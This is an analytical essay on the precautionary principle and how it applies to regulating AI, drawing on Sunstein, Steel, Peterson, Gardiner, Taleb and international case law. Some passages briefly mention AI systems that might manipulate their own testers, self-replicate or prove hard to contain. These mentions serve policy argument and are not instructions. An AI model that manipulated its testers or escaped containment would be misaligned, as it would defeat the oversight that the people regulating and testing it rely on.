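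He also concludes that every test is worthless to people who don't believe the scientists. Each group then relies on its own estimate of what is at stake, so one demands a ban while the other wants all restrictions lifted, even if neither estimate is extreme.

To use Kaivanto's model, officials need probabilities and a common unit for measuring every loss. They can supply both for a chemical with decades of data. For human extinction they would be guessing, and a small change in the guess can switch the model's result from prohibiting an activity to permitting it. The model is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for determining who is right.

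Regulators can sometimes create the conditions for an amber light by setting up a regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tries out a product under supervision. The trial is small and usually lasts about six months, so that a mistake does little harm. Kaivanto reports 142 active sandboxes worldwide in 2024. He thinks they suit particular applications of general-purpose AI models but not the models themselves. Such a model has no single use to try out, and the trial may fail to confine the danger. Häggström points out that developers must give a model to their own testers to test it, so a model that was very good at manipulating people would already be dangerous at that stage.

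### The presumption of freedom

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, formulated the "proactionary principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle. He considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable to humanity, perhaps critical, and would put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. In support, he notes that few people understood the most useful inventions when they were new. An official who had to license the laser in 1960 could have listed its dangers to the eye, but probably could not have foreseen its use in eye surgery or barcode scanners.

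Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends a similar idea, which he calls "permissionless innovation". Kaivanto quotes him as saying that governments should permit experiments with new technologies "by default" unless someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems if they develop.

This default has much in its favour. People can do countless things, and no government could give a reason for each one it leaves unregulated. Most mistakes are small, and people learn from them. A restriction also uses force against someone who may have done nothing wrong, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government must justify this on grounds that reasonable people could not simply reject.

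But people can fail to foresee harms as well as benefits. The chemists who introduced CFCs as safe refrigerants could not have foreseen the hole in the ozone layer. More importantly, a promise to deal with problems later is useless if the first problem is irreversible. Thierer's exception for serious harm might cover this case, but it doesn't specify what evidence would count as compelling when only the disaster itself would be conclusive. The presumption of freedom is sensible for most inventions because people can usually correct their mistakes, so the case for it is much weaker where they cannot.

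More's own principle is less permissive than its name suggests. He wants officials to count the costs of a restriction and the opportunities it destroys, and to favour measures proportionate to the probability and size of the effects. A supporter of the weak precautionary principle could agree with nearly all of this, apart from his position on the burden of proof.

Another defence of inaction rests on the moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Many people think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to fail to throw a rope to someone who has fallen in. Similarly, if a company causes a catastrophe, the government that permitted the activity has merely allowed the harm. But a government that bans a harmless product harms the people who would have made and used it. Governments should therefore, on this view, be slower to restrict activities than a simple comparison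 of harms would suggest.

The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is important, but it applies better to a passer-by than to a government. Protecting people from one another is a large part of what governments are for, and a lifeguard who doesn't throw the rope has failed at her job, even if she is not a murderer. Restraining someone who is about to push a stranger into a river is also not the same as pushing the stranger in. But a government often does not know whether the person it is restraining is dangerous.

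The distinction between doing and allowing harm can enter the calculation as an extra weight on harm that the government does itself, with the harm it allows still counted. In the example, a ban on average costs $9.9 billion and prevents $20 billion of harm. Tripling the weight on the ban's cost would lead the government to permit the activity, but doubling it would not. If the chance of harm were 10%, the weight would have to be more than 22 to justify permission. The distinction can therefore decide a close case, but it needs an implausibly large weight to justify permission when the expected harm is large.

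### Risk without consent

Permissionless innovation lets companies act without the consent of the people they put at risk, as well as without a regulator's approval. Häggström describes a family whose taxi is approaching an opening drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would obviously refuse, but the driver has at least asked them. Häggström complains that OpenAI's Sam Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives his products might endanger.

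As Häggström acknowledges, the comparison is unfair in one respect, because five minutes is a trivial benefit, while a powerful AI model could do a great deal of good. But a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably help. Someone who consents to a risk can weigh it against her own hopes and fears, and a company that decides for her replaces her judgment with its own.

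People judge such risks very differently. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he would accept a 2% chance that AI development would end in human extinction, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. He called this number his "Faust parameter". Häggström finds today's risk unacceptable and puts it well into double digits. He also warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would become more likely than survival after 35 releases. A regulator who assessed each model separately could therefore permit a total risk that nobody had agreed to.

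However, large projects can't all require every individual's consent, because a single objector could then stop a dam or a vaccine factory. Häggström accepts this, and cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything short of a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. He therefore asks for democratic consent, which would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject.

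Few policies have met that standard, and most safety laws have not. A more modest version is easier to defend. People would have consented to a danger, in roughly the way they consent to other laws, if an elected parliament had examined it, debated it in public and chosen to tolerate it, but not if the parliament had never taken up the question. The argument from consent supports the claim that leaving AI alone should be an open decision, with reasons that voters can examine, though it does not show that a government has to restrict AI.

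Governments have themselves taken such risks without the public's consent. Before the first test of an atomic bomb in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but ended their 1946 report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company wrote that the model was probably not yet able to replicate and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed". A wartime government made the decision in secret in 1945 and a private company made it in 2023, but neither asked the people who would have borne the consequences. A government's involvement therefore does not guarantee consent.

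### The duty to control private firms

Foreigners have no vote on how a government regulates its companies, but international law gives them some protection. A state is not normally responsible for what private firms do, though it can be responsible for failing to control them. In an early case, fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada drifted across the border and damaged land in the United States. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause such injury if the consequences are serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

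International courts later developed a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to do what it reasonably can to prevent serious harm. A state breaches the duty if it fails to do so, but not simply because harm occurs.

In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied this duty to states that sponsor private mining companies. A company may mine the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. The chamber held that the sponsor must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage by the company, and it treated precaution as an integral part of due diligence. A sponsor may not use incomplete science as a reason to disregard a risk if there are "plausible indications" of it.

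That threshold is much lower than the one in the Trail case, although the arbitrators in 1941 were dealing with damage that had already happened. The chamber's opinion was unanimous. But a sponsoring state chooses to vouch for its company and can refuse, while an AI developer does not need a state to sponsor it.

The European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) did not depend on state sponsorship. A dam at a gold-processing plant had broken and released water contaminated with cyanide. A father and son who lived nearby complained, but they could not prove that the cyanide had made the son's asthma worse. The court still held that Romania had violated the right to private and family life, because it had not seriously assessed the plant's risks or informed the public about them. Druzin and colleagues note that the judges cited the precautionary principle in support.

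A group of small island states then asked ITLOS what governments must do about greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. The tribunal advised in 2024 that "scientific certainty is not required" before states have to act. It added that due diligence is particularly relevant where private persons or companies carry out most of the activity. A state needs laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make them work.

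The clearest ruling on inaction is a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations. The court said that a state is responsible for its own failure to exercise "regulatory due diligence". It therefore considered irrelevant some governments' argument that they could not be responsible for what private companies emit. Under the opinion, a government can commit a wrong by not passing the laws needed to limit private emissions, which is close to a legal version of the argument that inaction is a choice. The breach exists even before anyone proves damage, and victims have to show that the omission caused their losses only if they want compensation.

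The opinion is not binding, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), though it carries authority. The court used the precautionary principle to help interpret other duties and did not treat it as a separate obligation. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the Uruguay River, it had refused to let the principle reverse the burden of proof, so its rulings do not support the strong version. The court also paid little attention to private companies in the climate opinion. A commentary from the University of Auckland suggests that this may strengthen the opinion by keeping the focus on governments.

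### Does the duty extend to AI?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states must regulate AI's extinction risk. They rely first on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Treaties apply it to pollution, chemicals and biotechnology, and an EU court has extended it to health and consumer safety. They also rely on the right to life. Human rights law does not bind private companies directly, but it obliges states to protect people from them.

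The second part of their case is stronger. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, and that a state can break this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate dangerous activities, such as waste sites and reservoirs near homes, at every stage from licensing to supervision. If a state must protect people from a badly run reservoir, it seems odd that it would be free to ignore something that might kill everyone.

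The same case law also contains obstacles. In 1997 the European court rejected a complaint from people who lived near a Swiss nuclear power station, because they had not shown that its new licence put them in serious, specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could argue that it also has time to act on AI, at least until the danger is close. Druzin and colleagues would answer that it may then be too late.

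Their claim that precaution is a general principle is more doubtful. In a 1998 ruling on Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel on genetically modified crops noted that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that general international law restricts the principle to the environment.

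The WTO rulings are old, and later opinions on seabed mining and climate change have strengthened the principle considerably. But those opinions concern the environment, so they do not resolve Trouwborst's objection. The International Court of Justice also had much firmer science to rely on in 2025 than exists for extinction by AI. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) attributes the court's confidence to stronger legal frameworks, a scientific consensus and widespread state practice. The judges set a strict standard of diligence because they found the risk to the climate "indisputably established". The risk of extinction by AI is not established to that degree, and no comparable body of treaties covers it.

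The duty to control dangers is older and broader than the precautionary principle. In 1949, in a case about naval mines off the coast of Albania, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It later applied a standard of due diligence to the duty to prevent genocide. So a government that knew an AI company was about to cause serious harm abroad would probably have to step in, whatever the legal status of the precautionary principle. Outside environmental law, it is unsettled how much evidence a government needs before it has to act. The precautionary principle lowers that threshold, and the case for regulating an uncertain extinction risk depends on lowering it.

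The law is clearer about what governments are allowed to do. In the hormones case, the WTO judges accepted that a responsible government may act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. Europe still lost, because the precautionary principle did not override its treaty obligations. A state that restricted dangerous AI models could rely on this reasoning if a trading partner complained, provided it had evidence of the danger.

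Enforcing a duty to regulate would be difficult. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, has joined the UN treaty on civil and political rights but has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. In a country where a court could hear such a case, the easiest failure to prove would probably be that the government had never properly examined the risk, as in *Tătar*. The International Court of Justice also expects states to seek the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm would be. A government that had studied the dangers of AI, published its findings and decided against new rules would be much harder to challenge than one that had never studied them.

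## Does the precautionary principle contradict itself?

A government that accepts responsibility for the dangers it does not regulate still needs a way to decide which activities to restrict. Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle cannot provide one, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle as a truism. He criticizes the strong version, which calls for regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He grants its supporters a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, so one person's unfounded warning would not be enough to require regulation. He criticized the same version again in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005).

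He begins by observing that every option carries risks. A restriction removes some of them but creates or prolongs others. It may deprive people of a benefit, as when long safety tests keep a good drug from patients who need it. It may also push people towards a dangerous substitute. When the American environmental agency tried to ban asbestos, for example, many of the likely replacements could cause cancer too. Restrictions also cost money, which can harm health because poorer people tend to be less healthy. If the strong version applies to every possible risk, it applies to these as well, so a government that followed it could neither permit the activity nor restrict it.

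Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a new nuclear power station. The operator can't prove that a catastrophic accident will never happen, so under the strong version the government must refuse. But the country would then probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, and the owner of a coal plant can't prove that burning coal is safe either. Going without the electricity would endanger people in hospitals and unheated homes. Building half as many reactors would leave some of the nuclear risk and some of the coal risk. Solar power might be better than all of these, but Sunstein notes that it has problems of cost and feasibility, and he argues that high costs are themselves a risk to health.

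This last step is the weakest. Sunstein cites one estimate that a life is lost for every $7.25 million spent on regulation, and another of one for every $15 million. A proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between five and just over 100 lives. On the first estimate, the spending itself could have caused nearly 30 deaths. Sunstein doesn't endorse either figure, and he acknowledges that researchers dispute whether the effect exists at all. His argument needs only the possibility that spending causes deaths, because the strong version of the principle, as he defines it, requires little more evidence than that. This part of the argument might fail under a slightly higher standard of evidence, though the coal plant would still be dangerous.

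The argument also assumes that the principle applies to the government's own measures as well as to private activities, but a legislature doesn't have to write the rule that way. Under an ordinary drug law, the maker has to show that a medicine is safe, but the agency doesn't have to show that refusing it is safe, and officials apply such laws every day without being paralysed. Sunstein can answer that the law gives clear instructions only because it leaves out the patients who die waiting. That is a serious objection, but a law can be arbitrary in this way without contradicting itself.

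Some philosophers have tried to justify the one-sided rule by distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that a regulation is itself an action, so the distinction counts against a harmful regulation.

### Why the principle seems to give clear advice

Most people who invoke the principle think they know what it requires. Sunstein argues they think so because they notice only some of the risks, and he uses psychology to explain which ones they notice.

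People dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. In one set of experiments, people who had been given coffee mugs valued them far more than people who had not. Similarly, an injury from a new drug feels like a loss, while the recovery that a blocked drug would have brought feels only like a missed gain. People also judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. They buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and gradually stop as the memory fades. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) describes how residents frightened by the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002 took precautions, including extra driving, some of which probably put them in more danger.

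Trust in nature has a similar effect. Many people assume that natural chemicals are safer than manufactured ones, an assumption that 85% of toxicologists disagreed with in a survey Sunstein cites. Lastly, people who concentrate on one problem tend to overlook the side effects of solving it. Someone who thinks only about pesticides and someone who thinks only about failed harvests will both find the principle clear, but they will reach opposite conclusions.

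These findings explain how people misuse the principle, but they don't show that governments are too cautious overall. Sunstein accepts that people are often short-sighted and too optimistic, and that they play down risks to avoid anxiety. Residents of flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. People may likewise underestimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, because they have no example to remember. The psychology therefore supports more caution about some dangers and less about others.

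### Catastrophes that are merely possible

The philosopher Neil Manson attacked a version of the precautionary principle he called the catastrophe principle, which requires the government to act against any activity that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, however weak the evidence. Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The usual objection to the wager is that there might instead be a god who punishes believers. Similarly, strict limits on carbon emissions might conceivably cause an economic slump, which might conceivably lead to a nuclear war. The catastrophe principle would then forbid the limits as well as the emissions.

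Manson's argument is easier to answer than Sunstein's because it works with any story that is not impossible, whereas Sunstein's depends on side effects for which there is some evidence. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) reported finding no authoritative formulation that requires action without any particular evidence of a hazard. Sweden's 1985 chemicals legislation, for instance, required a "reasonable scientific foundation".

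A government can also ignore any risk below a fixed probability. Sandin and colleagues imagine a food dye that gives one person in 10¹⁹ cancer over a lifetime, a risk that no sensible regulator would act on. To apply such a cut-off, officials need to know only whether the probability of harm is below it. But as Steel points out, a threshold can't settle a case in which the danger and the risk created by the remedy are both above it. It lets officials ignore the slump that leads to nuclear war, but it doesn't help them choose between nuclear power and coal.

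### Peterson's proof

Martin Peterson co-wrote that defence of the principle, but four years later he rejected it as a rule for choosing between actions. *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) offers two proofs that the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. He assumed that people can judge one outcome to be more likely than another, but not that they know the probabilities.

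In the first proof, a regulator must prefer the option that is less likely to be fatal and be indifferent between options that are equally likely to be fatal. If two vaccine factories have the same chance of a deadly explosion, the regulator must be indifferent between them even if one is more likely to produce a vaccine that works. Yet any sensible person would choose the more useful factory. Supporters of precaution can avoid this contradiction by letting ordinary benefits break ties. Stewart, who extended the proof, acknowledges in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) that these supporters might not accept the rule requiring indifference.

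The second proof does without that rule. The regulator must still prefer the option that is less likely to be fatal, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad, the risk is not negligible and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson showed that this requirement is inconsistent with three conditions taken together:

- **Dominance:** the regulator never prefers one option to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
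- **Total order:** the regulator can rank all the options, and the ranking is consistent, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **The Archimedean condition:** if the ordinary results of an option get somewhat worse, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

The contradiction comes mostly from the third condition, the Archimedean one. Suppose a safer reactor produces more expensive electricity. The condition requires that, for some improvement in safety, the regulator considers the two reactors equally good. But if that improvement is large enough for the precautionary principle to apply, the regulator must prefer the safer reactor.

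The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) that Peterson had assumed what he needed to prove. By Peterson's own description, the point of precaution is that some outcomes are too bad to risk even for enormous benefits. But the Archimedean condition, which he introduced for this proof, requires the regulator to trade the risk of such outcomes against the benefits. People who accept the principle will therefore reject the condition, and the proof gives them no reason to change their minds.

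Boyer-Kassem also objected that Peterson's regulator needs a list of possible outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most when nobody has such a list, as with CFCs. Stewart answers that the list can be provisional and vague, but that the principle can hardly guide anyone who has no idea what might happen. He is right about rules for choosing between options, though a government can still look for unknown hazards.

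Boyer-Kassem's third objection is that Peterson's version compares only the likeliest fatal outcome of each option. His example is a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant, though the numbers here are not his. Under plan X, any of four faults would kill the team, and each has a 10% chance of occurring. Under plan Y, only one fault would kill them, and it has a 20% chance. Plan X is twice as likely to kill the team, with a total risk of 40%. But Peterson's version compares the 10% with the 20% and recommends plan X, which no supporter of precaution would accept.

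A better formula would add up the fatal outcomes, but it probably would not end the dispute. Stewart proved similar results for cases in which people can't compare all the likelihoods or values involved. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, also found it difficult to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A regulator can consistently refuse all such trade-offs, but would then have to close every vaccine factory if doing so appreciably reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Few people would accept that, so most supporters of precaution need a version that allows some trade-offs.

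### Applying the principle to its own remedies

Sandin and colleagues used the threshold of evidence to answer the charge that the principle is absolutist. They also answered four other charges. One was that the principle is vague. They agreed, but thought that lawmakers could fix this by specifying each of its parts, such as the evidence it requires. To the charge that it is a value judgement, they replied that waiting for full scientific proof is one too. They also denied that it is unscientific, because a cautious regulator can read the evidence the same way as anyone else but require less of it before acting. These last two replies are convincing, but the charge of vagueness mostly stands until someone specifies the principle's parts.

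The remaining charge, that precautions create new risks, is close to Sunstein's. Sandin and colleagues answered that any decision rule leads to bad decisions if people apply it to too narrow a problem, and that governments should apply the principle to their own precautions as well. This is good advice, but applying the principle to precautions is also how Sunstein concludes that it leads to paralysis. Sandin and colleagues don't explain what to do when the principle forbids the same precaution it requires.

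Steel defines a version of the principle as a combination of a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. Regulators can choose different versions for different problems. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel requires *consistency* and *efficiency*. Consistency requires that the version recommending a precaution not also rule it out. Efficiency requires regulators to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

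One of Steel's versions of the principle is that an activity should be phased out or significantly restricted if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. This version can't justify banning nuclear power in a country that would replace its reactors with coal plants, because burning more coal could contribute to catastrophic warming. But it could justify replacing both nuclear and coal with solar power, if the country could afford it. Sunstein's problem is therefore a reason to reject one precaution and look for another.

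Steel's own example is climate change. He considers unchecked warming a possible catastrophe because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. An effective carbon tax would reduce the world's economic output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he doesn't consider a catastrophe, so the tax passes the test. In a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Manson objected that Steel never defines a catastrophe or explains how to compare an economic one with a medical one. The objection is fair, because many policies are harder to judge than the carbon tax, where the possible harm from warming is clearly catastrophic and the cost of the tax clearly isn't. Their costs fall somewhere in between.

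### Testing a pause in AI development

What the precautionary principle recommends depends heavily on its details, as the six-month pause in AI development proposed by an open letter in March 2023 shows. The version about plausible catastrophes seems to recommend the pause, because losing control of a powerful AI system could be catastrophic, and 2026 reports of unreleased models that were hard to contain make this at least plausible.

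The precautionary principle can consistently support a pause in AI development only if the pause itself could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. One worry is that if a single country paused, a less careful developer elsewhere could take the lead. Another is that people would wait longer for the benefits of AI. Stewart asks whether slower AI research would help to prevent human extinction or delay great improvements in the lives of millions. Suppose, for illustration, that better AI would save a million lives a year.

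| Proposed pause | Main danger from the pause | Is it consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, in one country | A less careful foreign developer takes the lead | No, if this could plausibly cause a catastrophe |
| Six months, for all leading developers | 500,000 people die who might have lived | Yes, unless 500,000 deaths count as a catastrophe |
| Ten years, for all leading developers | 10 million people die who might have lived | Probably not |

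The table supports a short pause by all the leading developers, if inspectors could catch cheating. It also supports Manson's complaint, because the last two answers depend on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Steel's phrase "many millions" would probably cover ten million deaths but not half a million, so a policy could pass the test despite causing half a million deaths, which would still be terrible.

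A supporter of the one-country pause could change the standard of evidence to results from laboratory tests. The difficulty of containing AI models might meet that standard, while a forecast about foreign developers would not, so the pause would be consistent with the principle. Steel allows regulators to adjust the standard to the problem, but this also lets them choose whichever standard gives the answer they want. They should at least set the standard before they know which policy it will support, and explain why the danger it excludes deserves less attention.

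Even a pause that all developers observed might fail the efficiency requirement. If a government could license each new model after safety tests for less than the cost of stopping all development, Steel's rule would favour licensing, provided that it was also consistent. Licensing might offer less protection, however. The rule works well for choosing between equally effective precautions, but when the more expensive one is safer, officials still have to decide how much the extra safety is worth.

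### How much guidance is left

The weak version avoids all these objections, and it is less trivial than Sunstein suggests. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly action on global warming until people were sure it was a problem, a position the weak version rules out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Steel's reading, it also rules out cost-benefit analysis when the probabilities that method needs are unknown. But the weak version only removes an excuse for inaction, and a government that accepts it still has to choose what to do.

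The strong version fails as a rule for all risks, but a legislature can apply it to one class of products, such as new medicines, if it has reason to think that permitting a bad product does more harm than delaying a good one. The case for the rule depends on comparing these two mistakes, much as Kaivanto does, so other products may need a different rule.

A version of the principle that is limited to catastrophes and includes an evidence threshold and Steel's consistency test can be coherent and still require more than the weak version. It gives clear guidance when only the activity could plausibly cause a catastrophe. If every precaution could cause one too, it provides no basis for choosing, and the government has to compare how likely and how bad the catastrophes are. Sunstein wanted regulators to make such comparisons from the start, though he too came to support a special rule for the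 worst cases.

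## When is it rational to guard against the worst case?

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He wrote that a government facing such risks might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the policy that eliminates the worst of them. Where officials know roughly how likely a catastrophe is, they can use a less drastic method called break-even analysis.

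In break-even analysis, a regulator works out how likely a harm would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost. Suppose a rule costs $20 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion loss by a fifth. If that chance is *p*, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × *p* × $10 trillion, which equals $20 billion when *p* is 1%. The regulator doesn't need to know *p* exactly, only whether it is above 1%. If scientists agree that it lies between 2% and 10%, for example, the rule is worth its cost.

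Sunstein gives a similar example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. A cybersecurity rule costs $100 million, and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range they fall, but the government should adopt the rule because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost.

The method fails when the range includes the break-even point, for example if *p* could be anything from 0.1% to 20%. Some theorists would then treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal. The answer also depends on how someone divides the possibilities. If the only two are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is a half, but listing "minor accident" separately lowers it to a third.

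### Choosing without probabilities

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it in a 2006 essay that Sunstein discusses at length. Under option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B because getting shot is the worst outcome, and you can apply the rule without knowing any of the probabilities. But if you learned that the chance of being shot was one in ten million and that B would almost certainly bring the slap, you might reasonably choose A. A regulator who has good probability estimates should therefore use them.

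Missing probabilities are not enough to justify maximin either. Gardiner took his conditions for using it from John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Rawls thought maximin suited that choice but called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. In Gardiner's version, a government should guard against the worst case if:

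- it has no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are;
- it cares little about the gains it would give up by playing safe;
- the worst outcome of not playing safe is unacceptable.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree. The requirement excludes stories like Manson's, in which limits on carbon emissions lead to nuclear war. But a government that dismisses a scenario as far-fetched is in effect judging its probability to be very low. Even maximin therefore depends on a rough judgement of probability to determine which outcomes count.

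Gardiner thought climate change met his conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein rejects the last point. He argues that much more expensive energy would probably increase poverty and unemployment, and that no government can treat those harms as unimportant.

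*There is no core to precaution*, another reply to Gardiner, argues that no single formula captures precaution, citing the varied precautions that navigators take. A captain in fog, for example, might slow down, post a lookout or stay in port. This is a good objection to the claim that Gardiner has found the core of the precautionary principle, but his conditions could still be a sound guide to one kind of decision.

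### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are missing, starting with the one he finds weakest, that Gardiner's version is trivial. If a society can remove a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, it obviously should, and nobody needs a theory to see that. Sunstein largely accepts this but replies that real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices. Eliminating the worst case in every possible pandemic, for instance, might require people to stay at home indefinitely. The useful question is whether to follow maximin when the sacrifice is large, and Gardiner's conditions don't support doing so.

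Another objection, which economists made against Rawls in the 1970s, is that only someone with infinite risk aversion would use maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which is absurd. Sunstein answers that the example includes probabilities, while maximin is meant for choices made without them. He grants that the objection has force when officials know the probability lies in a narrow, low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

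His answer is correct but meets only part of the objection. Even when nobody knows any probabilities, maximin requires people to give up any gain, however large, for the slightest improvement in the worst outcome. Gardiner's condition about gains is meant to prevent this, so anyone who drops that condition to make the rule less trivial must answer the objection again.

Other economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know how dangerous the cars are. Similarly, someone can draw a ball from an urn without knowing how many are blue, and an observer can't learn the number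 from that choice. He thinks there is also no good basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

A follower of Friedman could reply that a rational person should act as if she had probabilities, since otherwise her choices may conflict with one another. But consistency alone does not tell her which probabilities to use. A regulator who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and one who puts it at 30% can both be consistent, and they will support very different laws.

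The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as a 2% to 30% chance that a pandemic will become catastrophic. He agrees, and says only that the exceptions matter and that "we are living with some of them".

Giving the worst outcome extra weight may also be justified when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes whatever their probabilities. If a risk-avoiding government tripled the weight it gave to the $10 trillion loss, the $20 billion rule would break even at a probability of about 0.33% instead of 1%. This approach is moderate because the government still compares the danger with the cost of avoiding it.

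### How much does playing safe give up?

Sunstein concludes that whether to guard against the worst case should depend on how much worse it is than the other bad outcomes and how much society loses by avoiding it. He illustrates this test with two options, without assigning probabilities.

| | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 10 | −5 |
| Bold option | 15 | −6 |

Maximin favours the cautious option because its worst outcome, −5, is better than the bold option's worst outcome, −6. Whether that is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for. If 15 is a much better life than 10 and the difference between −5 and −6 is a minor inconvenience, people should choose the bold option. If −5 means surviving and −6 means dying, the cautious option looks much better.

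The same reasoning applies to a new technology that could bring annual net benefits of $2 billion at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would lead the government to ban it, although a country can easily survive a loss of $10 million. Here Sunstein would consider the opposite rule, maximax, under which people choose the option with the best possible outcome.

He also worries about a society that applies maximin to one danger after another. Suppose it faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser disasters, some of which are 90% likely. Spending all it can to eliminate even one of the catastrophes may look prudent by itself, but could leave nothing for the disasters that are very likely to happen.

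Sunstein's test improves on Gardiner's conditions because it compares the gains with the danger and doesn't require the gains to be small in themselves. To apply it, officials must be able to say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not only which is worse. The test also gives no clear answer when the bold option's best outcome is far better than the cautious option's and its worst outcome is far worse. Sunstein admits that no simple rule covers such cases and that they require judgement. When the danger is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he is inclined to take strong precautions and accept that some may prove unnecessary.

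### Risks that nobody can take twice

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a stricter rule, which applies even if the probabilities are known. They are concerned with ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, cannot win it back because he has nothing left to bet. For humanity, ruin would be extinction or the collapse of the natural systems that people depend on.

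Small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. With a 1% chance of ruin each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. In an example from Taleb and colleagues, someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk 100 times has a 99% chance of surviving, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has only about a 37% chance. Each decision to take the risk might look reasonable on its own. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

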